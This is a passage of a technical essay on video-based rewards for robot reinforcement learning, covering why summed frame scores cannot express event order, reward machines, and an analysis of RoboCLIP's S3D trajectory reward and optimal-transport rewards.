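Wybitul and colleagues include videos of someone heating a banana in a microwave and of someone putting one in without turning the microwave on. A banana looks much the same after a few seconds of heating, so the last frames may not differ. If a light comes on inside the microwave, the middle frames will differ. A sum of frame scores could then reward the light, but it would also reward leaving the light on.

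The same dataset includes videos of similar objects being shuffled. Once a coin is hidden under one of three identical cups, no single later frame shows which cup it is under. A viewer has to follow that cup from the moment the coin disappears, and a few widely spaced frames may not be enough.

The last frame may also fail to show whether an end-state goal was met if the object is hidden. Goyal and colleagues asked workers to film "Putting [something] behind [something]" and also to pretend to do it without leaving the object there. If the thing in front is large enough, both videos end on the same picture. The middle of the video shows whether the hand comes back empty or still holding the object.

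Some processes are never visible. A robot arm can press a peg into a hole with twice the necessary force and produce the same pixels. No score computed from the video can detect the extra force, whether it uses one frame or all of them, so the robot would need another sensor.

### When a still picture reveals movement

A single photograph can show that something moved, if the shutter stayed open long enough to blur it, but not which way it moved. The blurred picture is an average of everything that happened during the exposure, and an average doesn't depend on order. *Learning to Extract a Video Sequence from a Single Motion-Blurred Image* (2018) explains that with n moving objects, 2ⁿ combinations of directions fit the same picture. *Moment-Reenacting* (2026) still treats this ambiguity as its main problem.

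Motion blur could help a frame-by-frame score tell a runner from a statue, but not an opening drawer from a closing one. A robot could also easily exploit such a score by shaking its legs on the spot, which blurs them too.

A frame that shows a splash gives more information. It also settles the direction of the diver's motion, because splashes don't happen in reverse. But a reward that scores each frame for splashes would also reward splashing about, and a stone can make a splash too.

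The position of a hand can also indicate the direction. *Time Reversal Symmetry for Efficient Robotic Manipulations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a simulated door that a robot can push shut but has to grasp by the handle to open. A frame with the gripper on the handle therefore suggests opening. But the robot could also hold the handle while closing the door, so the clue's reliability depends on how often it does that.

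### When physics fixes the order

A reward only has to distinguish between attempts that the agent can make. If an episode starts with only raw ingredients, the robot has to bake the cake before icing it, so a picture of the iced cake is enough to show that it did both in order. In that case, "Bake the cake, then ice it" is an end-state goal, even though it is worded as a process. If the robot could instead take a finished cake from the fridge, the picture would no longer show that it had baked and iced one.

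In *Retro-Actions*, Price and Damen (2019) sorted the Something-Something labels by what happens when their videos run backwards. For 34 labels, the action stays the same. Another 32 swap with an opposite label, and 28 turn into a realistic action that has no label in the dataset. The other 80 look unrealistic in reverse. For 64 of the 66 labels that stayed the same or swapped, viewers had no clear preference between real and reversed videos.

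Playing the video backwards therefore shows a different but realistic action for 60 of the 174 labels. A score that ignores frame order is most likely to reward the wrong behaviour in these cases.

Price and Damen's 80 unrealistic reversals are of two kinds. Some break the laws of nature, such as a dropped object that rises from the floor. An agent can't do this, so its reward never has to rule it out. Others are merely unlikely, such as taking a plate from the cupboard, drying it and placing it on the drying rack. People rarely do that, but a robot in training tries many things that people rarely do. If the reward for putting away the dishes ignores order, the robot could earn it by unloading the cupboard.

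### When the goal depends on the start

"Put the cup back where it was" has a visible end state, but that state depends on where the cup started in each episode. Two videos can both end with the cup on the left of the table, even though it started there in only one of them. Scoring the last frame against a fixed description gives both the same score, so the score has to compare the last frame with the first to tell them apart.

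Suppose a robot is told to wash a cup and put it back. Comparing the first and last frames isn't enough to score this, because a robot that never touched the cup would leave it in the same place. The score also needs evidence from the middle of the episode that the robot washed the cup.

The table shows which scores can express each kind of goal, assuming no discounting and an encoder that detects everything visible in its input. The frame and clip scores are summed over the episode.

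| Kind of goal | Last frame | Sum of frame scores | Sum of short-clip scores | Ordered whole video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible end state: drawer open | Yes | Yes, if the agent can stay there | Yes, if the agent can stay there | Yes |
| State to be held: kneeling | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Direction of change: opening, not closing | Only if the start is known and the end looks different | Only through the end state | Yes, if repeating the movement doesn't pay | Yes |
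| Repeated motion: walking | No | No | Yes, if a clip shows the pose changing | Yes, if the frames are close enough together |
| Subtasks in a fixed order: top drawer, then bottom | Only if the order leaves a trace | Only if the order leaves a trace | Only if one clip covers both | Yes |
| Manner, forbidden place: not over the laptop | No | Yes, with a large enough penalty | Yes, with a large enough penalty | Yes |
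| Manner, speed: opening slowly | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the input preserves timing |
| Exact count or duration: three knocks | Only if the scene keeps a record | Only if the scene keeps a record | Only if it fits in one clip or the scene keeps a record | Yes, if the input preserves every repetition and the timing |
| No lasting trace: heating a banana | No | Only if some frame shows it, and longer then pays more | Only if some clip shows it, and longer then pays more | Only if it was visible at some point |

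## Why no sum of frame scores can express an order, and what memory changes

A robot has to press a red button and then a green one. Both buttons spring back and nothing lights up, so later frames don't show which came first. Let A be a frame of the gripper pressing the red button and B a frame of it pressing the green one. No choice of frame scores makes "A then B" the best attempt.

### The two-step proof

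The argument rests on four premises:

1. The score of a frame depends only on that frame. Write f(A) and f(B) for the two scores.
2. The return is the sum of the scores, with the same discount factor γ at every step.
3. The episode has two steps, and the robot can press either button at each.
4. The goal ranks "A then B" above every other attempt.

By the first two premises, the returns of three of the attempts are

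A then B: f(A) + γf(B)

B then A: f(B) + γf(A)

A then A: f(A) + γf(A)

The first return exceeds the second by (1 − γ)(f(A) − f(B)). If γ is between 0 and 1, this is positive only if f(A) > f(B). The first return exceeds the third by γ(f(B) − f(A)), which is positive only if f(B) > f(A). No values of f(A) and f(B) satisfy both conditions. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the first difference is always zero, so "A then B" ties with "B then A".

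The table gives the returns for γ = 0.9 and two choices of scores.

| Attempt | f(A) = 1, f(B) = 0.8 | f(A) = 0.8, f(B) = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | 1.72 | 1.70 |
| B then A | 1.70 | 1.72 |
| A then A | 1.90 | 1.52 |
| B then B | 1.52 | 1.90 |

When frame scores are summed, the robot does best by pressing the higher-scoring button twice, just as the runner did best by holding its highest-scoring pose. Scoring only the last frame also fails, because "A then B" and "B then B" get the same value.

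Without the third premise, frame scores can favor the right order. If each button jams after one press, the robot can only choose the order, and with discounting, giving red a higher score makes pressing red first score higher overall. But the advantage is only 0.02 in the table and would be 0.002 with γ = 0.99, so a little noise in the encoder's scores could reverse it.

The second premise matters too. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) allows the discount to vary from step to step. Let f(A) = 0.5 and f(B) = 1, and suppose rewards count in full after a red press but not at all after a green press. "A then B" now earns 1.5, and the other three attempts earn 1 each. This is equivalent to ending the episode at the first green press, so if an episode is still running, the robot hasn't pressed green yet. No single frame contains that information. The method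 has limited use, though, because for "red, green, red" the episode would end before the last press.

### Short clips only postpone the problem

A score for two neighbouring frames can show which way something moves, so it might seem able to capture order. Let the robot return to a home position H after each press, and compare two routes:

H–A–H–B–H

H–B–H–A–H

Each contains the same four transitions: home to red, red to home, home to green, and green to home, so without discounting, the sums are equal.

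The two-step proof also applies with discounting. Let a be the discounted score of a trip to the red button and back, and b the same for green. Pressing red then green earns a + γ²b, green then red earns b + γ²a, and red twice earns a + γ²a. These are the earlier formulas with trips in place of frames and γ² in place of γ, so they lead to the same contradiction.

A longer clip can show the order of the two presses only if it covers both. If clips have k frames and the robot spends at least k − 1 frames at home before, between and after the presses, the two routes contain exactly the same clips. For 16-frame clips, each wait needs to be only 15 frames, or 1.5 seconds at ten frames per second.

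### The general result

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) asked the same question about all Markov rewards, which may depend on the action as well as the state. They considered three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, each of which must earn more than every policy outside the set; an ordering of policies from better to worse; and an ordering of trajectories of a given length. Either ordering may leave some pairs unranked. For each kind, they proved that at least one environment has a task that no Markov reward can express.

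One of their examples has two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. In terms of a robot, it lifts two boxes in turn and must use a different arm for each. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for lifting the first box with the left or right arm, and L₂ and R₂ those for the second. The acceptable attempts earn

L₁ + γR₂ and R₁ + γL₂

and the unacceptable ones earn

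L₁ + γL₂ and R₁ + γR₂

The two acceptable attempts have the same combined reward as the two unacceptable ones, L₁ + R₁ + γ(L₂ + R₂). If each acceptable attempt earned more than each unacceptable one, the acceptable pair's total would have to be larger, which contradicts this equality. Which arm should be used for the second box depends on which was used for the first, and a sum of separate rewards has no term that depends on both choices.

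The same method applies if we relax the first premise of the button proof and let a frame's score depend on the time. With only two steps, a clock is enough, because the designer can reward red only at step one and green only at step two. Now add a third step and let the robot wait at any point. "Red, green, wait" and "wait, red, green" both succeed, while "red, red, wait" and "wait, green, green" both fail. At every step, the two successes contain the same pair of frames as the two failures, so the combined return of the successes equals that of the failures. A clock therefore expresses the order only if the robot must also follow a fixed schedule.

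Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists. For each policy, it computes how often the agent is expected to take each action in each state, with later visits given less weight. A policy's return is the sum of the unknown rewards weighted by these frequencies. Each requirement that one policy beat another is therefore a linear inequality, and linear programming finds the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest margin. If that margin is zero, no Markov reward expresses the task.

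The algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with unacceptable ones that differ from an acceptable policy in just one state. If the acceptable policies beat these, they beat every unacceptable policy, because any series of one-state improvements from an unacceptable policy to the best one has to pass through this group.

For the buttons, the program would have to make both (1 − γ)(f(A) − f(B)) and γ(f(B) − f(A)) positive, which is impossible, so it would report that no solution exists. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but its input must include how the environment responds to every action, which a designer who starts from a camera and a sentence describing the goal rarely knows.

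To see how common inexpressible tasks are, they drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the 200 sampled sets had no Markov reward. The expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. But random sets of policies don't resemble household instructions, so we can't infer much from this about how often a real instruction would have no Markov reward.

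Another of the theorem's original examples concerns two policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reasonably reject it because the two policies produce identical behaviour, but they accept the example with different actions. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates the theorem as saying that every finite environment has an inexpressible set of acceptable policies. That is stronger than the original theorem and can't be quite right, since an environment with one state and one action has only one policy.

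### Limits that have nothing to do with order

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study three other classes of task. The first combines several rewards. A single Markov reward can rank policies the same way only if the combination is equivalent to a weighted sum, which rules out goals such as maximizing the worse of two results. The second involves caution about risk, such as preferring a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. They prove that, with a discount factor of at least 0.5, no Markov reward can reproduce an existing reward with any of the usual forms of caution added. The third concerns what an agent could do, such as "always be able to return to the start". A designer can write a reward for this in one known environment, but generally not one that works in every environment.

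Their explanation of the first two classes also applies to the buttons, although none of the classes is about the order of events. In their setting, where episodes have no fixed end, some stationary policy always earns the highest return from a Markov reward. A stationary policy chooses its action from the present state alone, so if the robot is in the same state at home before and after pressing red, it can't reliably go to red the first time and green the second.

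They also show that, for any single deterministic stationary policy, some Markov reward makes it optimal. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Abel and colleagues, which concerns whole sets and orderings. Skalse and Abate prefer orderings because training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward also has to rank imperfect policies correctly.

### The memory objection

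One could object that the state in these proofs is too small. If it also recorded whether the robot had already pressed red, a Markov reward could credit pressing green only after red.

Bowling and colleagues show how far this goes. They start from preferences between histories, including histories that depend on chance, and require them to satisfy the four standard axioms of rational choice. There is then a utility u that gives each history a number. Define the reward for a step as the amount it adds:

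r(step, history) = u(history with the step added) − u(history)

As with the rewards for getting closer to a goal picture, the sum leaves only the utility of the complete history and a constant. So any goal that satisfies the axioms, including "red, then green", has a reward that can be added up step by step, but the reward at each step may depend on everything that happened before.

A Markov reward without that memory requires a fifth axiom. Roughly, a first step may weaken or remove the agent's preference between two ways of continuing, but may never reverse it. The two-box example breaks this rule because starting with the left arm makes the agent prefer the right arm next, and starting with the right arm makes it prefer the left.

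Storing the full history quickly becomes impractical. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) estimates that naively expanding the state to include the history makes the state space grow as (states + actions) raised to the power of the history's length. With 10 states and 4 actions, a five-step history gives 14⁵, or 537,824.

### A reward machine

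Most goals need far less memory than that. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) uses a small automaton, which has a limited number of internal states and moves between them when certain events occur. Each internal state has its own rule for rewards. In the paper's example, an agent in a grid of rooms has to fetch coffee and take it to an office.

The machine starts in state u₀, where nothing earns a reward. Picking up coffee moves it to u₁, while reaching the office leaves it in u₀. Reaching the office in u₁ earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. This description leaves out some decorations that the agent must not step on. The table shows the four possible sequences of two events.

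| Events | Machine's states | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | u₀ → u₁ → end | 0, 1 |
| Office, then coffee | u₀ → u₀ → u₁ | 0, 0 |
| Coffee twice | u₀ → u₁ → u₁ | 0, 0 |
| Office twice | u₀ → u₀ → u₀ | 0, 0 |

Only the correct order earns a reward, which no sum of frame scores could achieve. Arriving at the office sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0, so the reward is not Markov in the agent's position alone. Adding u₀ or u₁ to the state makes it Markov. In a grid with 10 positions, that gives 20 combinations instead of half a million histories. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) similarly describes the machine as keeping just enough memory to make the reward Markov again.

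The machine can also speed up learning. When the agent reaches the office without coffee, the learning algorithm can work out what the same move would have earned in u₁, so the agent learns the way to the office before it has ever carried coffee there.

A finite automaton can't count without limit. It needs only a few states to check for three knocks on a door, but for the goal "knock as often as the visitor did", it would need more states for every extra knock. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) replaces the automaton with a richer monitoring language that can handle counting.

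More expressive rewards can be harder to optimize. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 ways of specifying an objective in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that none of them can express everything the others can and also be easy to optimize with current methods. One of the 17 allows any function that assigns a number to a whole trajectory. They consider optimizing it generally intractable, but a particular video score may be much easier to learn from than an arbitrary function.

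### Where the memory has to go

The memory objection is therefore correct about rewards in general, but it doesn't help a per-frame reward computed with a pretrained encoder. The encoder receives a picture of the robot at home, which looks the same before and after the red press. Adding a note of the press to the simulator's state doesn't change the picture. If a lamp stayed on after the red press, the picture would show that the press had happened, and a sufficiently good encoder could then score the last frame correctly. Abel and colleagues make a related point in defence of their theorem. They take the environment's states as given, and memory changes what counts as a state.

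Without a lamp, someone has to build the memory outside the encoder. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume a labelling function that detects events such as the agent picking up the coffee. In a simulator, detecting such an event takes a line of code. With a camera, a network has to recognize it, perhaps by checking whether a frame's similarity to a description passes a threshold. Ordered-coverage rewards build their memory from frame similarities to a demonstration.

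Mistakes then have larger effects. In an ordinary sum of frame scores, one misjudged frame changes the total slightly. But if the network wrongly detects coffee once, the machine moves to u₁ and stays there, and the agent can collect the full reward by walking to the office without coffee.

The policy also needs the memory. In the corridor, the agent should turn towards the coffee in u₀ and towards the office in u₁, so it can't choose a direction from its position alone. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for serving food only if it washed its hands earlier, and warns that an agent that ignores this dependence will act suboptimally. One solution is to give the policy the machine's state. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that adding a perfect machine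 state to the agent's observation makes the task Markov. Another is to use a policy network with its own memory.

The policy needs some record of the past even when the reward scores the whole video. A perfect video encoder could rank "red, then green" above every alternative, but if the policy receives only the robot's present position, its input at the home position would not show which button comes next. During training, this failure would look like a poor reward even though the reward was right.

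### Missing motion and missing history

Some failures of a frame-by-frame score come from information missing in each frame rather than from adding up the scores. A simulator can reward a runner at each step for its forward speed, and running then scores higher than standing still. The total is still a sum over steps, but each term now includes the speed, which an ordinary sharp frame doesn't show.

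Two successive frames can show which way a body is turning. Subramani and colleagues mention earlier work that used a learned reward to train a simulated robot to do backflips. That reward scored one transition at a time, and each transition includes the states before and after an action. A backflip therefore doesn't require a score for the whole video, even though no single frame shows one.

In the red and green button example, the robot's exact position, speed and grip at home can all be the same before and after it presses red. Adding another camera or a speed sensor wouldn't show whether it has already pressed red, because both measure only the present.

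The coin hidden under one of three cups falls between these cases, because its location is part of the true present state but doesn't show in the picture. *Rewarding DINO* acknowledges that its own image-based reward has this limit and can give two different situations the same value if the relevant part is out of view. Its two cameras usually show the whole scene in Meta-World. When they don't, the paper notes that a reward model that has a memory or receives the entire trajectory can still be theoretically sound. An X-ray camera would also find the coin, but it wouldn't show which button the robot had pressed first.

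## Scoring the whole attempt against a description or a demonstration

RoboCLIP, presented by Sontakke and colleagues in 2023, scores a robot's whole trajectory, so its reward could in principle reflect which button the robot pressed first. The goal can be either a sentence or a demonstration video.

### From 128 pictures to one number

An episode lasts 128 steps, and the camera records one frame at each step. When the episode ends, the program keeps every fourth frame, 32 in all, because S3D was trained on 32-frame clips. It then crops each frame to a central square of 250 by 250 pixels, so anything outside that square has no effect on the reward. S3D turns the 32 frames into a single embedding v, a list of 512 numbers.

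The goal needs an embedding d in the same space. A sentence goes through S3D's text encoder. A demonstration video goes through the same sampling, cropping and video encoder as the attempt. The reward at step t of an episode that ends at step T is then

r(t) = 0 if t < T

r(T) = d · v

Every episode has the same length, so discounting shrinks all the final scores by the same factor and doesn't change their ranking. Sontakke and colleagues train the policy with PPO, a standard algorithm that collects a batch of episodes and then makes actions more likely if they led to better returns than expected. They then either test the policy as it is or train it further on the task reward.

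S3D itself stays unchanged. Its training videos show people performing more than 23,000 tasks, according to *HowTo100M*, but no robot manipulation. Sontakke and colleagues hoped that the variety of people, rooms and camera angles in these videos would produce embeddings that depend on the action and not on who or what performs it.

The reward is the plain dot product, so it depends on the length of v as well as its direction, and a perfect copy of the demonstration isn't guaranteed the highest reward. If the demonstration has the embedding (1, 0), an exact copy scores 1, but an attempt with the embedding (2, 2) scores 2, although its cosine similarity to the demonstration is only 0.71. When Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) reran the method in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, scores for different successful videos of the same Meta-World task differed by up to a factor of 1,000. They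 had to rescale the scores to between 0 and 1 before their own learning algorithm could use them.

How S3D produces v also matters. According to Miech and colleagues, its convolutional layers reduce the 32 frames to four positions in time. The network averages the features over these positions and over the picture, and a final linear layer turns the average into the 512 numbers. A linear layer and a dot product both preserve averages, so the reward is exactly

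d · v = ¼ (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄)

where s₁ is the score the first position would get by itself, and so on. If each position depended only on its own quarter of the episode, RoboCLIP would be a sum of four clip scores. It could then fail to distinguish pressing red then green from pressing green then red, just like the short clips discussed earlier. But each position also draws on the surrounding frames, and in a network this deep, that window can cover the whole video. The order of events can therefore affect the reward, but only if the earlier layers have already encoded it, because the final average discards which position came first.

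### Rewards from a sentence

Before training any robots, Sontakke and colleagues checked whether the score followed progress in Meta-World. For each task, they took ten videos with different amounts of task reward and measured how closely that reward correlated with the videos' similarity to each of several sentences. The correlation was always highest for the task's own sentence. The sentences included both "robot closing green drawer" and "robot opening green drawer", so the score apparently separated two opposite actions. However, the drawer ends up shut in a successful closing video and open in a successful opening video, so the score could have separated them without using the direction of movement.

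They then trained agents to close a drawer, close a door and press a button, using one sentence to describe each task. The sentence for the door was "robot closing black box", which describes what the simulated door looks like. Before any training on the task reward, these agents earned more than twice as much task reward as agents trained with two older methods, GAIL and AIRL.

GAIL and AIRL train a second network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from a demonstration, and reward the agent for behaviour that the network classifies as demonstrated. Each received one demonstration as a list of simulator states, which is more precise than video. RoboCLIP does better than both with one demonstration, but GAIL and AIRL usually need many, and the comparison doesn't show which approach would do better with a hundred.

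The charts also show task reward per episode, which gives credit for partial progress, so an agent may earn twice as much reward and still not finish the task. Sontakke and colleagues state in the paper that the agents could complete all three tasks, but on their project page they write that the agent trained with the door sentence moved towards the door and failed to finish. The agent trained with a demonstration video did close the door, and the drawer closed with either kind of goal.

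A weakness with sentences would be consistent with how the text encoder was chosen. Miech and colleagues compared several ways of processing the narration, including a transformer, which can use word order. On a test of finding cooking clips from a description, the transformer ranked the right clip in the top ten 26.7% of the time, compared with 35.0% for a simple encoder that ignores word order. They concluded that matching the main keywords was usually enough for this training. A robot's reward may need more than keywords, since a video of an arm closing a drawer shows most of the same objects as a video of an arm beside a closed drawer.

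Later researchers have had less success with RoboCLIP as a baseline. *RL-VLM-F* (2024) reports that the text version performed poorly on three Meta-World tasks, and Gumbsch and colleagues found that the video version solved none of the four they tried.

### Rewards from a demonstration

For Franka Kitchen, a simulated kitchen that looked less like S3D's training videos, Sontakke and colleagues used one demonstration video per task, recorded in the same kitchen. The tasks were to move a kettle, slide open one cabinet door and swing open another. The task reward rose only as the object approached its goal position, so agents earned nothing for moving the hand to the right place. Agents trained with GAIL and AIRL generally never touched the objects, but Sontakke and colleagues report that RoboCLIP's agents solved all three tasks.

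A demonstration can also come from outside the robot's environment. For the Meta-World tasks of pressing a button and opening a drawer, the demonstrations were stock animations of a hand pressing a red button and opening a green drawer. For opening a door, the demonstration was a phone video of a person opening a fridge in a lab kitchen. The agents again earned two to three times as much task reward as those trained with GAIL and AIRL. According to the project page, one robot moved close to the button but missed it, and the other two grasped the drawer and the door handle but didn't open either fully. The score had evidently directed each robot to the right object, but it was too noisy to get the last part of the movement right.

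In another experiment, the goal was to close a drawer, but the only demonstration showed a robot pressing a button. They edited the embedding by subtracting the one for the words "red button" and adding the one for "green drawer". Write b for the embedding of the button video, and w and g for those of the two phrases. The reward for an attempt is then

v · (b − w + g) = v · b − v · w + v · g

The attempt earns reward for resembling the button video and for matching "green drawer", and loses reward for matching "red button". No term in this sum measures whether the robot pushed the drawer in particular, so v would already have to encode the connection between the push and the drawer.

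Even so, training on the edited goal produced a higher task reward than training on a sentence alone. It also beat training directly on the dense task reward, which is surprising because an agent trained to maximize that reward should, with enough training, score at least as well on it. That agent's training was probably too short or went badly, so this result is weak evidence that the edited score is a better training signal.

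The same algebra applies to several demonstrations. If d is the average of two demonstration embeddings, then the reward is the average of the two separate scores:

v · ½(d₁ + d₂) = ½(v · d₁ + v · d₂)

Suppose one demonstrator reaches round a pot on the left and another on the right. The average rewards some resemblance to both, and the attempt that scores best may not succeed by either route. Sontakke and colleagues found in their tests that one demonstration worked better than two or four, and they suggest this kind of blending as the reason. Using the higher of the two scores would avoid the blending, since the agent could then follow either demonstrator.

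On harder Meta-World tasks, such as pushing a coffee mug or turning on a tap, a policy trained using RoboCLIP and a sentence often moved the arm to the object without completing the task. Sontakke and colleagues then trained the policy to imitate one demonstration that included the robot's actions as well as its observations. This raised the task reward by about 200%, and they report that it turned the partial successes into complete ones.

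Switching from the video score to the task reward was less reliable, and performance became unstable in some runs. Sontakke and colleagues suspect this happens because the task rewards are much larger than the video scores, which leaves PPO's estimates of future reward badly scaled when the task rewards begin.

### The copied arc and the twisting wrist

The agents in the kitchen copied the demonstrated movements as well as the result. In the sliding-door demonstration, the arm swept round in a wide arc. The trained agent made the same sweep, missed the cabinet the first time, then adjusted and reached the handle. In the hinged-door demonstration, the demonstrator twirled the robot's wrist. The agent twirled it too, missed the handle, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge.

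A reward for the door's final position would give no reason to copy the wide arc or the turned wrist. The copying is certainly evidence that the reward depended on the middle of the video. Sontakke and colleagues also take it as evidence that S3D encodes motion, even in a kitchen it wasn't trained to recognize. But a single frame can show that the arm is off the direct path or that the wrist is turned, so a score that averaged the frames without regard to their order might have produced the same habits.

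They also judged the resemblance by watching videos of two tasks. A stronger test would use two demonstrations of the same task, one with the twirl and one without, and check whether each agent copied the demonstration it was given. Comparing each agent's movements with a shuffled version of its demonstration would help show whether order mattered.

Copying the style isn't always desirable either. The twirl was a quirk of the demonstrator, and the agent copied it but missed the handle. The designer therefore has to choose a demonstration in which every visible detail is acceptable.

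### The comparison with CLIP

An experiment by Sontakke and colleagues seems to directly address the difference between frames and videos. They used CLIP to measure how similar the last frame of each episode was to a sentence, and used that similarity as the reward. The resulting agent performed very poorly. They suggest that CLIP recognizes the objects in a frame but has no information about motion or whether the task is complete.

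The experiment can't establish this, because the CLIP version differed from the successful one in four ways.

| | Successful version | CLIP version |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | S3D | CLIP |
| Pretraining | Narrated videos | Still images |
| Input from the episode | 32 frames | Last frame |
| Goal | One demonstration video | A sentence |

The last row may matter as much as the others. Sontakke and colleagues switched to demonstration videos in the kitchen because sentences work only where the scene resembles the encoder's training data. Their chart doesn't name the task in this experiment, but if the task was from the kitchen, a sentence might have failed with S3D too.

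Earlier evidence also makes the missing frames a doubtful explanation. Last-frame scores were good enough for the robots in *PixL2R*, and CLIP's failure in Ma, Liang and colleagues' simulated kitchen suggests it has trouble with such scenes for other reasons. A single clear picture also shows whether a cabinet is open, so CLIP's failure to reward an open cabinet would be a failure of perception rather than a limit of last-frame rewards.

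Changing one thing at a time would give a clearer answer. The experimenters could keep S3D and the demonstration but replace all 32 frames of the attempt with copies of the last one. If the agent still learned the task, the earlier frames would be unnecessary. If it failed, they would have to check that the cause wasn't S3D handling frozen video poorly, since its training clips rarely resemble one. To test the order alone, they could shuffle the original 32 frames.

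In a cleaner comparison, they kept the number of frames and the kind of goal the same but replaced the pretrained S3D with one whose weights were random, because even an untrained network can sometimes give useful rewards. The pretrained network did better, so the pretraining contributed something, although this doesn't show whether the useful part was motion, objects or the position of the arm.

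After a fixed amount of training, Sontakke and colleagues kept the version of each policy that had earned the highest task reward, and this choice affects all these results. Suppose an agent opens the cabinet halfway through training, then drifts into a movement that scores higher with S3D but leaves the cabinet shut. They would have published the earlier, successful version. The results therefore show that training on the score produced a good policy at some point, but not that the policy would have stayed good. Outside a simulator there is no task reward to select with, and Sontakke and colleagues acknowledge that a person would have to watch the robot's progress.

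### One score for 128 actions

If a robot arm swipes past a drawer, comes back and closes it, PPO receives one reward for the whole sequence. If the episode went better than average, PPO tends to make every action in it more likely, including the swipe. It becomes clear that the swipe didn't help only after many episodes, some with the swipe and some without.

PPO reduces this problem by training another network to predict the return from the present state and crediting the actions after which the prediction rises. This works less well when the reward depends on the whole trajectory. Two attempts might reach the handle in the same position, one by a wide arc like the demonstrator's and one by a straight line. Even if they continue identically, S3D can give them different scores. A prediction based only on the present state can't distinguish them, so it will be roughly the average of their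 scores.

Like the distance rewards described earlier, RoboCLIP's score can still differ between two failed attempts. Most of what the agent can learn early in training probably comes from these differences, provided they reflect progress.

Giving the reward only at the end also takes less computation, since the large network runs once per episode instead of at every step. Gumbsch and colleagues still rewarded their agents this way in 2026, using a newer kind of model that judges success from a video. They also stopped episodes from ending early when the robot succeeded, because the agent would have learned of its success from the early ending even if the model had missed it. RoboCLIP avoids the same problem because its episodes always last 128 steps.

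### What 32 frames and 512 numbers leave out

If the reward uses one frame in every four, an event that lasts four steps or more will appear in at least one frame, and an event that lasts two steps has an even chance of appearing. Events between the chosen frames don't affect the reward, so a robot could knock a cup and steady it again between frames without lowering its reward.

The gaps between sampled frames grow with the length of the episode. Taking 32 frames from 500 steps keeps about one in 16, so an event that lasts five steps has roughly a one-in-three chance of appearing. Other methods use fewer frames. *Video-Language Critic* (2024) uses 12 evenly spaced frames, which would be about one in 42 in a 500-step episode. Gumbsch and colleagues gave their main model five frames from each 100-step Meta-World episode. When Luo and colleagues tested RoboCLIP against MVR, they replaced S3D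 with ViCLIP, which takes eight frames.

Sparse sampling also makes motion look faster. S3D was trained on clips with ten frames per second. If a robot takes ten steps per second, 128 steps last 12.8 seconds, but the 32 sampled frames would match a training clip of only 3.2 seconds. The robot therefore appears to move at four times its real speed, and at almost 16 times in a 500-step episode. A demonstration sampled at the same rate would be sped up equally, so the two could still match, but a sentence such as "slowly opening a drawer" might not match the sped-up video.

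The network can also process videos that are shorter or longer than 32 frames. The notes to the released model, *S3D HowTo100M*, say that 16 frames work reasonably well but recommend 32, as in training. Giving the network all 128 frames would close the gaps, but it would then average over 16 positions in time instead of four, so a brief event would make up a smaller part of the result.

This averaging is a particular problem for tasks with several parts. Suppose a robot must open a cabinet, take out a cup, fill it and close the cabinet, and each part takes up a quarter of the video. If each of the four positions mainly reflects its own quarter, leaving out the filling lowers only one of the four scores. If opening the cabinet scores highest, the agent may do better by repeating it, much as the runner did better by holding one pose. S3D's wider window could prevent this, but its training did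 little to encourage that, because the clips were so short that each typically showed part of one action and never a whole chore.

RoboCLIP's experiments don't show how serious this is, because none of the tasks has several parts that must happen in order. Closing a drawer, moving a kettle and turning on a tap all leave a visible result, and the task rewards measured the positions of objects, not how the robot moved them. In principle, the robot could have learned all of these tasks from a good score of the last frame. Only the two copied flourishes depend on how the robot moved.

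## Keeping frame similarity but enforcing the order

RoboCLIP's reward can reflect the order of events only if S3D has encoded that order in its 512 numbers. A third design doesn't need the encoder to represent order. It uses an ordinary image encoder to compare single frames of the attempt with single frames of a demonstration. A separate rule turns these comparisons into a reward and determines whether order affects it.

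The rules below all start from the same table of distances d(t, j) between frame t of the attempt and frame j of the demonstration. The program embeds every frame of both videos and usually computes each distance as 1 minus the cosine similarity of the two frames' embeddings. The rules differ in which frames they pair up.

### Optimal transport

Optimal transport finds the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, compare it to reshaping a pile of sand, where the work depends on how much sand has to move and how far. Here, each of the attempt's T frames holds 1/T of the sand, and each of the demonstration's N frames must receive 1/N. Let μ(t, j) be the amount that goes from frame t to frame j. The program chooses the μ with the lowest total cost, and the reward at step t is

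r(t) = −Σⱼ μ(t, j) d(t, j)

*Teach a Robot to FISH* (2023) describes an early robot reward of this kind, meant to avoid the unstable rewards of methods like GAIL, whose second network keeps changing during training.

Because every demonstration frame must receive its share, this reward can express some goals that a sum of frame scores can't. Suppose half the frames of a running demonstration show the legs apart and half show them passing. A robot frozen with its legs apart matches only half the demonstration, so it no longer outscores a robot that runs. Similarly, if a microwave runs for 30 of the 100 steps in a demonstration, attempts score higher when it runs for 30 steps.

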